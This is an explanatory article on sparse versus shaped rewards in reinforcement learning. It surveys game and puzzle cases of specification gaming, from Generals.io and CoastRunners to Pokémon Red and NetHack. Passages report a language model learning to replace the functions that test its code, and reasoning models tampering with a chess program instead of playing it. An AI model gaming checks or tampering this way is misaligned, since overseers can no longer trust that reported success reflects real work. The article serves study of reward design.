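Straka and colleagues trained their final agent without shaping for seven days on four GPUs. It then played on the game's public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, counting some games played after the two months.

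This agent also beat the 2025 agent, which had used shaping, by 22 games to 1, and the one loss was due to a failed connection. The new agent had a different kind of network and far more training, so the result is little evidence about the effect of rewards. But it does show that an agent trained only on wins and losses can get past the crude aggression that Straka and Schmid saw.

The researchers set the discount factor γ to 1, so the result kept its full weight throughout the game. Their self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. At γ = 0.99, a win after 730 turns would have had less than a thousandth of its full weight on the first turn.

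Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the advantage of shaping narrows further with more training. Each agent in the comparison trained on about 2.6 billion turns of play and the final agent on about 40 billion, but the researchers list no experiment in which a shaped agent trained for that long. Such an agent might have reached the final agent's level in half the time, or it might have ended up stronger.

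Fast software made training without shaping practical. The simulator that Straka and Schmid built in 2025 ran about 3,500 turns per second on an ordinary 12-core processor, and would have needed more than four months to play 40 billion turns. The new simulator ran up to 42.8 million turns per second on a single GPU when the players moved at random. A designer whose game runs slowly might have to stop training while shaping still has a large advantage.

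OpenAI found something similar in a small Dota 2 run, where agents rewarded only for wins and losses also learned, but more slowly than with dense rewards. In both games, self-play gave the agents plenty of wins to learn from, and the Generals.io agents also had the curriculum.

### Puzzles that a video model rarely solves

Sparse rewards fared much worse where success was rare and training didn't start with an easier version of the task. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate a video of a puzzle's solution from a picture of the puzzle. A program checked each video against the puzzle's rules. The model had first learned to imitate correct solutions, after which it solved 66.1 per cent of mazes but only 2.4 per cent of FlowFree puzzles, in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that must fill the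 grid without overlapping.

The researchers compared a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for any other video with dense rewards for partial solutions. For mazes, they multiplied a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for respecting the walls. A path that scores 0.9 for connection but 0.2 for walls gets 0.18, so the model gains little by drawing a line straight through them. For FlowFree, they added four scores:

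- 0.35 for keeping the original dots
- 0.30 for connecting the cells of each colour
- 0.20 for filling the grid
- 0.15 for valid paths between the dots

The success rates on 1,000 test puzzles of each kind were:

| Training | Maze | FlowFree |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| Then a reward for success only | 72.9% | 2.5% |
| Then dense rewards | 72.2% | 7.9% |

In the mazes, the two rewards did equally well: the difference of 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 puzzles could easily be chance. In FlowFree, 1,000 training steps with the sparse reward did not improve the success rate, while the dense reward more than tripled it.

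The learning algorithm helps to explain the difference. For each puzzle, the model generates a group of 16 videos, and training makes the videos with above-average rewards more likely. A video's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 videos fail, they all receive a reward of 0, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and the model learns a lot from it.

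If the model solves each puzzle with probability p, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

For p = 0.661, 99.9 per cent of groups of maze videos are useful. For FlowFree, where p = 0.024, the figure is only 32 per cent. The true figure for FlowFree is probably lower, because the model is likely to solve some easy puzzles often and most others never. Larger groups would help, but even if all the puzzles were equally hard, the model would need 95 videos per puzzle for 90 per cent of groups to include a success. Generating videos takes a lot of compute, so the researchers settled on 16 per group. The dense reward lets the model learn from failures too, because a video that joins half the colours scores higher than one that joins none.

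This comparison is less controlled than the one in Generals.io. The dense-reward model was trained on mazes, FlowFree and a third puzzle together. If the sparse-reward models were trained on one puzzle at a time, that difference in training could explain some of the gap in results. The runs also weren't repeated with different random seeds, so it's unclear how much the results vary.

Even with dense rewards, the model failed on 92 per cent of FlowFree puzzles. The reward weights may partly explain this. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a video can earn 0.85 out of 1 without a single valid path. The researchers also had to penalise the model for straying too far from its starting behaviour, because otherwise it could produce implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the checking program.

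### What the dense reward measures

Another study of video models is less favourable to sparse rewards in mazes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, state that a reward for completing the task is not enough. They trained their model with

R = 0.3 · exact match + 0.5 · precision + 0.2 · fidelity

The first term is 1 if the video follows the shortest route exactly and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of the route completed before the first mistake, and the third measures whether the maze stays unchanged. On a ten-step route in an unchanged maze, a video that makes its first mistake at the seventh step scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. A video that makes a mistake at the first step scores 0.2, and a perfect one scores 1.

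After this training, the model followed the shortest route exactly in 61.1 per cent of ordinary mazes, up from 33.3 per cent. It reached the goal by any route in 75.0 per cent, down slightly from 76.4 per cent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, exact matches rose from 4.2 to 30.6 per cent, while the success rate again fell by about one percentage point.

The reward explains this pattern. A video that leaves the shortest route at the third step earns no more if it still reaches the goal than if it gets lost. Training therefore rewarded the model for copying the shortest route but gave no extra reward for recovering from a wrong turn. The training succeeded for a designer who wants short routes, but the rise in reward brought no improvement for one who only wants the goal reached.

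These figures compare reinforcement learning with imitation, so they don't show whether a sparse reward would have done worse. Zhu and colleagues' maze results are more direct evidence that a sparse reward can be enough when the model already succeeds often.

### Language models that write programs

Dense rewards can also help when the test for success is unreliable. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes experiments with language models learning to write programs. The sparse reward was 1 or 0, and the dense reward gave credit for partial results when the program ran. Dense rewards led to better programs with each of three collections of tests. The gain was larger when the researchers didn't filter out invalid tests.

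Dense rewards can be less sensitive to faulty tests than sparse ones. Suppose a programming problem has 40 tests and one of them is wrong. A correct program fails that test, so it receives 0 if the reward requires passing every test, but 0.975 if the reward is the share of tests passed. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of such problems contain at least one faulty test, and an all-or-nothing reward gives correct programs 0 on those problems. Dense rewards don't have this advantage in games such as Generals.io, where the rules determine the winner without error.

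But partial credit doesn't close loopholes in the tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a language model on programming problems where it could replace the function that tested its work and so pass without solving the problem. The reward was 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the model still learned to replace the tests. Partial credit raises the expected reward for a genuine attempt, but replacing the tests can still earn the full reward for passing.

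## Cases where an added reward replaced the goal

In the Generals.io experiments, shaping helped agents win. In other projects, designers added a reward to help the agent, but the agent pursued that reward instead of the goal.

An agent can pursue an added reward instead of the goal for two reasons. The unwanted behaviour may have the highest return, in which case better training only makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Or the intended behaviour may have a higher return, but the agent hasn't found it. Designers can tell which by calculating the return of each behaviour under the training reward and discount factor. They have to change the reward in the first case, but more training or better exploration may be enough in the second.

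### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

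On each lap, the bicycle moves toward the goal for half the distance and away from it for the other half, with no penalty for moving away. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre gained on the goal. A lap with a radius of 30 metres is 188 metres long and earns about 60. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight to it earns 1,000, but only once. The circling agent passes that total after about 17 laps, or 3.1 kilometres, and can keep earning more.

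Whether circling was the best policy depends on the discount factor. The straight route earns about three times as much reward per metre as the circle, so an agent that ignores everything beyond the next minute should ride straight. If such an agent circles, it is stuck with a worse policy, perhaps because it cannot yet steer without falling. The online list *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the loop as physically stable, which would make it easy for an untrained agent to learn. Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the reward, which they said "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

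They went on to solve the combined task, using one neural network to keep the bicycle upright and another to steer. The general fix for this kind of reward is to penalise the agent as much for retreating as it is rewarded for approaching, as potential-based shaping does. Randløv's later *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* used a reward of −1 for falling and 0 for every other step in a task that involved only balancing. An agent can't gain extra reward by repeating anything in that task, but it also has no reason to ride anywhere in particular.

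Retellings have changed the story. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the bicycle as circling the goal instead of the starting point. Parr describes an added reward for balancing that builds up until it outweighs the reward for arriving. Such a reward could fail that way, but the passage Klassen quotes describes a different one.

### When looping pays

Suppose an agent can collect a bonus b every k steps forever, or walk n steps to a prize P that ends the episode. The two choices are worth

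loop = b · γ^k / (1 − γ^k)

prize = P · γ^n

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a bonus of 1 collected every 10 steps indefinitely has a discounted value of about 9.5. A single reward of 10 after 100 steps has a discounted value of about 3.7, so the agent should keep collecting the bonus. Pursuing the single reward would be better only if it were larger than about 26 or no more than five steps away.

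Changing the discount factor γ doesn't make the prize worth more than the loop. At γ = 0.999, the prize is worth 9 and the loop 99. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only 0.54, but the prize is worth less than 0.001. The prize comes closest when γ is just below 0.99, where the loop is still worth 2.6 times as much. An agent that loops has learned correctly, so to stop it the designers have to change the bonus or the prize.

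### The soccer player that kept touching the ball

In a similar story, designers wanted a robot soccer player to score and added a reward for getting to the ball. According to Parr, the player "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. If every touch earns a reward, this behaviour may well maximize total reward.

The story's origin is unclear. Parr gives no source, and *Specification Gaming Examples* credits the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell that introduced potential-based shaping. But all the experiments Klassen presents from that paper take place in grids, so Ng and colleagues were probably reporting someone else's experience.

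One candidate is a team that entered the 1998 RoboCup simulated soccer competition. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, bred its players by genetic programming, which repeatedly mixes and alters the programs that score best. Their scoring rule rewarded players for getting near the ball and kicking it, but the paper reports no vibrating player. The rule would also have made vibrating a poor strategy for any team able to score goals.

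Andre and Teller's rule rewarded six achievements, from least to most important: getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponent's half, moving at all, scoring and winning. Each counted for more than all the less important ones combined. Kicking could improve a player's score by at most about 0.01 in a match, however often the player kicked, while each goal improved it by 1. The small rewards helped early teams that could not yet score goals, and had almost no effect on later teams that could. The evolved team finished in the middle of the rankings, with one win, one draw and one loss.

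The vibrating player is therefore best treated as an anecdote. Neither retelling gives the size of the reward, the training method or the repair.

### Rewards that misread progress

A reward can also fail by measuring progress badly. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark from 58 levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps to reach the end of a level. They wanted agents to finish levels quickly. The reward at each step was the change in Sonic's horizontal position, scaled to total 9,000 over the whole level. A bonus for finishing started at 1,000 and fell to zero over about five minutes.

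Running back and forth adds nothing to the total under this reward, because each step left subtracts as much as a step right adds. But some levels require the player to go left. In one part of Labyrinth Zone, the player has to turn back and find another way forward. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to get back to where the detour began, and the total reward stays below its earlier peak until then.

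Without discounting, the detour is clearly worth it, since the rest of the level lies beyond. With discounting, it may not be. Suppose Sonic runs left for m steps, losing 1 per step, and then runs right forever, gaining 1 per step. The detour is worth

(2γ^m − 1) / (1 − γ)

which is positive only if γ^m is above one half. At γ = 0.99, the value Nichol and colleagues used for PPO, m can be at most 68 steps, or about four and a half seconds of play. If half of a 20-second detour goes left, m is about 150, and even an agent that knew the whole level would do better to stand still. This is the same mistake as leaving γ out of a potential-based reward.

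For training, Nichol and colleagues therefore added a wrapper that rewards the agent only when Sonic gets further right than before in the same episode. The agent no longer loses reward for going left, and it can't earn reward for the same stretch twice. They report a sizable improvement.

The repair has limits, as the paper acknowledges. The wrapper doesn't tell the agent when to turn back, so the reward is zero for 20 to 30 seconds. The reward also depends on how far Sonic has already been, which the current screen doesn't show, so two identical screens can lead to different rewards. With the wrapper and a million steps of practice on each test level, Rainbow scored an average of 2,749 and PPO 1,489, compared with 7,438 for people. The rewards are only one possible reason for the gap, because the agents also had little practice and had never seen another level.

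In a simpler example of misread progress, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. DeepMind (2020) reports that they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the block upside down instead of lifting it. This was much easier and still earned the reward, so more training would probably not have changed the behaviour. Rewarding the arm only when the red block rested on the blue one would have prevented it.

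### Penalties that make it better to quit

A small cost per step, meant to make an agent hurry, can teach it to die early instead.

Suppose a level takes 200 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, a reward of 30 for finishing and a penalty of 1 for dying. Without discounting, finishing is worth 30 − 20 = 10 and dying at once is worth −1, so the reward appears to favour finishing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the step penalties total 8.7 and the reward for finishing is worth only 4.0. Finishing is then worth −4.7, which makes dying at once the better choice.

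The designers could raise the penalty for dying. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 if the agent plays forever, so a penalty above 10 makes dying always worse than playing on. But a large penalty for failure can make an agent timid, as when GT Sophy pulled over to let every other car pass.

Clear documented cases of game-playing agents ending episodes to escape a cost per step are hard to find. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent in the Atari game Road Runner that killed itself at the end of level 1, but it did so to avoid losing in the harder level 2, not to escape a running cost. In Müller and Kudenko's grid, some agents kept returning to a square where an episode had once ended, mainly to get the reward that the shifted potential added to the final step. The calculation shows that a cost per step can lead an agent to end an episode early,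 but there is little evidence of how often this happens in games.

### Pokémon Red

One agent trained to play the Game Boy game Pokémon Red showed several of these faults. The player explores a world of connected maps, catches creatures called Pokémon, and trains them to fight. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO to get through roughly the first fifth of the game. The work builds on a popular 2023 video of an earlier agent by co-author Peter Whidden.

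In most experiments, the agent started with Squirtle, a water Pokémon that does well against Brock, the first gym leader. It then had to cross a cave, Mt. Moon, to reach Cerulean City, where the second gym leader, Misty, lives. The researchers added up four rewards:

| Reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each important battle or quest step completed |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map square visited for the first time in an episode |
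| Healing | 2.5 times the share of its health that each Pokémon regains |
| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a team total of 22, and 0.125 per level after that |

The lower reward rate for levels above 22 was meant to stop the agent from fighting weak wild Pokémon endlessly. The healing reward had no such limit, and it did not subtract anything for lost health. Restoring one Pokémon from zero to full health earned 2.5, more than the reward for a step in the story.

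The researchers then changed the rewards and the starting Pokémon, training five agents for each combination. These were the average results:

| Starter and reward | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all rewards | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 |
| Squirtle, no level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 |
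| Squirtle, no navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Squirtle, 10 times the navigation reward | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Charmander, all rewards | 69% | 53% | 2% | 26 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 88% | 0% | 3 |
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 |

Results varied widely between training runs, especially for Misty, so the smaller differences mean little.

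### Healing for profit

With Bulbasaur, the agents learned to fight wild Zubats in Mt. Moon. Zubat has an attack that drains its opponent's health, and Bulbasaur has one that drains it back. The fight could go on almost forever, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur's health rose. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, where healing earned another reward.

The discount factor was 0.997. Suppose, for illustration, that Bulbasaur regains a tenth of its health every 20 steps and earns 0.25 each time. If this continues forever, its discounted value is about 4.0. An event that earns 2 but is 500 steps away has a discounted value of 2 × 0.997^500, or about 0.4. The agent was probably choosing the behaviour with the higher discounted reward.

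Some of the agents that started with Charmander found a similar trick. They fought wild Pokémon near the starting town and went home to the player's mother, who heals the team for free. At least one of the five runs did this, and the same happened in two other experiments. Runs with the same starter had the same reward, so some may have got further in the story only because they never discovered the trick.

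Removing the healing reward stopped these exploits, but agents that start with Squirtle then hardly ever visited Pokémon Centers, compared with about 19 visits per episode normally. A player whose whole team faints restarts at the last Center visited, so these agents had to walk all the way back from the starting town. They still reached Cerulean City but seldom got much further. A reward that also penalised lost health would have removed the gain from the Zubat fights and kept the immediate feedback for healing, but Pleines and colleagues did not test one.

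### Walking, levels and badges

Without the navigation reward, the agents visited only about 35 squares per episode and completed none of the milestones. But when the researchers multiplied it by ten, which made 40 new squares worth as much as an event, the agents did almost nothing but explore. They avoided even battles and menus, because these took steps they could have used for walking.

The level reward may have been unnecessary. Agents trained without it completed slightly more of the 7 milestones on average (4.6 compared with 4.2), and their strongest Pokémon reached the same level, about 27. Pleines and colleagues suggest that these agents concentrated on events, most of which are battles that raise levels anyway.

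The reward for events was also flawed, because collecting an optional potion earned as much as beating a gym leader. Agents often skipped the gym leader Misty, who is hard to beat, and continued towards the next city. The researchers suggest that important events may need a larger reward.

### Choosing the nearest Pokémon

In another experiment, the agent began earlier in the game and chose its own starter. It consistently picked Charmander, a fire Pokémon that is a poor choice against Brock. Choosing any starter immediately earned event and level rewards, and Charmander was the closest. Reaching Squirtle took one more action and reaching Bulbasaur took two.

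One step of delay reduces the event reward of 2 by 0.3 per cent, or 0.006. The fight with Brock comes more than 3,000 steps later, by which point a reward of 2 has shrunk to about 0.0002. Even if choosing Squirtle turned certain defeat by Brock into certain victory, the discounted reward would not make up for one extra step at the start. Better exploration would therefore not have changed the agent's choice. Pleines and colleagues had tried discount factors up to 0.9995, at which the reward for the fight would have kept about 22 per cent of its value, but settled on 0.997.

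No version of the reward got the agents past a small tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To cut it down, the player has to find an item, teach a move to a suitable Pokémon and use the move from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. Pleines and colleagues expect that agents would need another reward to learn it, and warn that each refinement of the reward could give agents something new to exploit.

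### Penalising the loops

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers only the opening minutes of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle. Its early agents paced between two squares to collect small rewards for movement, or pressed the same button repeatedly.

Their published reward still includes 0.2 for each unit of distance moved. With a discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would earn about 200 before any penalties, ten times the reward of 20 for reaching tall grass. They could have removed this term, since the agent also earns rewards for new squares, but they penalised repetition instead. The agent loses a little reward when it visits a square more than three times, repeats a pattern of actions or keeps returning to the same small area.

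Large penalties made training collapse, so the researchers reduced them by a factor of about ten, to between 0.02 and 0.2. They don't establish why the large ones failed. An untrained agent repeats itself constantly, so it may have been penalised so much that the occasional reward for progress made no visible difference.

They also gave the agent a map of the squares it had already visited. The map did not change the reward, but it showed the agent which squares could still earn reward, which Sonic's screen does not show. In a comparison over 300,000 steps, the map raised the share of the starting town that the agent explored from 12 to 41 per cent.

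With the penalties in place, the share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent, based on 1,000 episodes before and 1,000 after. But the researchers counted an episode as having a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or set off the pattern detector more than 20 times, and the agent lost reward for both. The fall shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties, not that it learned to make progress. By the end of training, agents left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes and reached the grass in about 60 per cent, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents trained without the penalties.

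## Cases where the game's own score misled the agent

The agent that rode a bicycle in circles was trained on a reward its designers had written. Other agents went wrong even though their designers added no rewards and used only the game's own points. These cases help settle whether shaping causes the distortion or whether any measurable proxy for the true objective can cause it.

### The boat that never finished

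OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and trained the agent on the score.

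The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, returning each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat can get by completing the course normally. The agent had therefore not simply failed to discover racing, and more training on the same score would have made it better at circling.

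The scoring rule and the course together caused the circling, so a designer who read only the rule could not have predicted it. Suppose a race lasts three minutes and passes 60 targets, and the three targets in the lagoon reappear every eight seconds. Circling for three minutes hits about 67 targets. If they took ten seconds to reappear, circling would hit only 54, and the agent would do better to race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such stories, likewise suggests that the agent would probably have raced if the targets had stood elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon.

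OpenAI's researchers suggested several remedies, including imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's play, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Their post doesn't report testing any of these, or rewarding an agent only for finishing the race, so we don't know whether an agent with that sparse reward would have learned to race or learned nothing.

### Points as a shaping reward for people

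In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the same boat as an example of badly designed reward shaping. They call the points for the targets a shaping reward and say that it changed the best policy, as shaping can when it isn't potential-based. The points came with the game, though, and were not added by OpenAI to help the agent.

Both descriptions can be right. OpenAI's training code used the score as the whole reward. But the points are also a shaping reward relative to the true objective of finishing first, because they give extra feedback along the way. The game's designers added them for human players. Dharna and colleagues note that developers often refine a game's scoring over years to guide how people learn to play it. A person hitting targets still remembers that there is a race to win, but the points were the agent's only reward.

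Adding potential-based shaping to the score would not change the best policy, which is circling, so the designers first have to supply a reward for the race itself, such as 1 for finishing. They could then keep the points as guidance and subtract the total when the episode ends. Without discounting, the total reward would be 0 for circling and 1 for finishing.

An example from StarCraft II suggests that it matters little whether researchers or a games company wrote the reward. Researchers built the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of team battles, and added a dense reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. As with the games company's reward in CoastRunners,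 agents could collect the reward repeatedly from something that renews itself.

### Dying to replay a level in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from the Coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known "score exploit" in which the agent deliberately dies at a precise moment on level 1. It then has to repeat part of the level, where it earns more than it could on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

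Suppose replaying level 1 earns 3,000 points, while a beginner would earn only 500 with the same life on level 2. The beginner then scores more by dying on level 1. An agent that could earn 5,000 on level 2 would score more by moving on, but an agent that keeps dying on level 1 gets little practice on level 2. Saunders and colleagues therefore call the exploit a local optimum, meaning a policy that scores better than similar policies but is not the best overall. Unlike in CoastRunners, the score here favours playing on, provided the agent can learn to play well enough.

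A wrapper that ends the episode at each lost life would remove this incentive, because the points from the replay would no longer count.

Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths without changing the score. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and blocked moves that would have killed it on level 1. A neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over. The network stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. The agent ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The network's training data probably contained few examples like this, and it failed to prevent the death.

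The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples and trained the network again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no supervision. But dying still earned extra points, so the agent could still benefit from any fatal move the network failed to recognise.

They also trained an agent whose actions nobody blocked, but which lost more reward for each death than it could gain by dying. This penalty made avoiding death the best policy, but the agent did not reliably follow it. It died much less often than the unsupervised agent, yet its death rate did not appear to be approaching zero. At times it got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly, despite the huge penalties.

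### Farming points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping across all the platforms of a pyramid while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, which improves a neural network by trial and selection:

1. Make 798 copies of the network and change each one's weights slightly at random.
2. Let every copy play one game.
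3. Rank the copies by their final scores.
4. Combine the changes from the best 50, giving the highest-ranked the most influence, and start again.

One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick over and over.

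Another agent completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. The same network triggered this bug in only 8 of 30 test games, which began slightly differently, so its average score of 263,242 isn't typical of its games with or without the bug. The other two training runs under the same conditions averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

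The evolution strategy learned only from the final score of each game, so its feedback was as infrequent as a win or loss. It still found two ways to collect points without playing on. Both tricks exploited what the score measured, so giving the score less often would not have prevented them.

Two choices in the experiment probably contributed. The researchers let games continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If games had ended at the first lost life, an extra life would have been worth nothing. They also didn't clip the rewards, and they noticed that agents in several games concentrated on whatever earned the most points, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility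 ran out.

### NetHack's score and the way to the amulet

In a single-player game, a score that usually reflects good play can also misdirect the people who design agents for it. To win NetHack, a player has to descend about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface to "ascend". *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to build a program that could do this. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, breaking ties by median score and then mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

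The organisers knew that the score was a rough guide. Higher scores generally go with better play, and the average in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people was 6.98 million. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. The best entry passed 30,000 points in about one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the stronger characters. It was nowhere near winning those games, even though it had more than twice the minimum score for a win.

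Using the median added a second distortion. The competition gave each program a mixture of strong and weak characters and a fixed time for all its games. Suppose three games score 1,000, 5,000 and 30,000. If the program abandons the third game at 6,000 points, the median stays at 5,000, but the mean falls from 12,000 to 4,000. Some entries quit once they reached a certain score, to save time. Others stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where weak characters meet fewer dangerous monsters. This probably made starvation a more common cause of death, since a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

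The three highest-placed entries in the competition were hand-written programs that learned nothing, although Dharna and colleagues cite it as a case of agents learning to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters for points. The best entry with a neural network used it only to learn to fight, and the team wrote the rules for exploring the dungeon. That entry was among those that showed signs of keeping to the first level, so its programmers had probably told it to. A poor measure can therefore mislead the people who build an agent as well as a learning algorithm. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had pursued points at the expense of progress, and proposed ranking future entries by milestones.

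Researchers have since measured progress in NetHack separately from the score. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for language models, bases its measure on records of human games, including how deep players got, how experienced their characters became and whether they went on to win. The measure runs from 0 per cent at the start to 100 per cent at ascension. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains its agents on changes in the score, because these give frequent feedback, but uses BALROG's measure as its main test of progress. In *MaestroMotif* (2024), agents trained in various ways to get high scores did poorly on tasks that required them to navigate the dungeon and interact with it. One of these agents had learned by copying an expert, so weak exploration can't fully explain the poor results.

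The mismatch also occurs in games other than NetHack. *TextQuests* (2025) tests language models on Infocom's text adventures, whose scores were meant to reward people for exploration and cleverness. In some of them, such as *Moonmist* and *Witness*, a player can finish without reaching the maximum score. The benchmark therefore counts checkpoints on the way to the end and reports them separately from the score.

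### When only winning or surviving counts

In all these games, rewarding only the result would remove the incentive to collect points. But a program still has to determine what counts as winning, losing or surviving, and agents can exploit gaps in its rules too.

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy VII published a program that played Nintendo Entertainment System games. It used a recording of human play to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, then tried to raise them. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy had not rewarded it for surviving, but such a reward would encourage the same behaviour. Suppose an agent gets −1 for losing and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its return is −0.37 if it loses after 100 steps, −0.007 if it loses after 500 steps and 0 if it pauses forever. The designers could prevent this without changing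 the reward by removing the pause button from the agent's actions.

A tic-tac-toe program that was scored only on winning played other programs on an unlimited board. It learned to place its mark at an enormously distant position. Its opponents crashed when they tried to extend their representation of the board that far, so it won.

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but neither team earned any for using the objects. Dharna and colleagues recount that the first version had no outer boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

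The agents then learned much of what the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading rooms with boxes and climbing over walls with ramps. But they also exploited faults in the simulated physics. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelters. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

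When a seeker surfed to a hider and found it, the reward measured the result correctly. The researchers also wanted strategies that would make sense in a world with ordinary physics, but neither the reward nor the rules specified this. Dharna and colleagues distinguish such flaws in the environment from flaws in the reward, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The usual repair is to fix the simulator. But the researchers also changed the reward because of the endless running, so even this experiment did not end with a reward for the result alone.

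An agent can exploit simulator flaws that nobody programmed. Ha and Schmidhuber (whose work Dharna and colleagues also describe) trained an agent to play the shooter Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. In some of the imitated games, the agent moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing. The researchers warned that such a policy will fail in the real game because it relies on situations that the network predicts wrongly. Agents can exploit a faulty test for success in the same way, as the NetHack agent trained with Motif did by hallucinating its target.

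Language models have looked for loopholes in games they weren't trained on. In 2025, Palisade Research told reasoning models to beat a stronger chess program, and some tried to tamper with its software instead of outplaying it.

### Why these stories give no failure rate

People retell these cases because they are striking. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection would not include an agent that earned points by playing normally. A designer therefore can't use the number of anecdotes to estimate how likely a score is to mislead an agent, or to judge whether rewarding only the game's final result would be safer.

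*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) comes closest to giving a rate. An appendix sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore, and in 22 of them an agent can reach a high score with simple random exploration. The researchers list eight of these (36 per cent), including Road Runner, Kung-Fu Master and Seaquest, as games where such an agent finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the stated objective. They call the list rough and don't set out the evidence for each game. They also didn't check for such exploits in the 17 harder games, which include Q*bert, where Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two.

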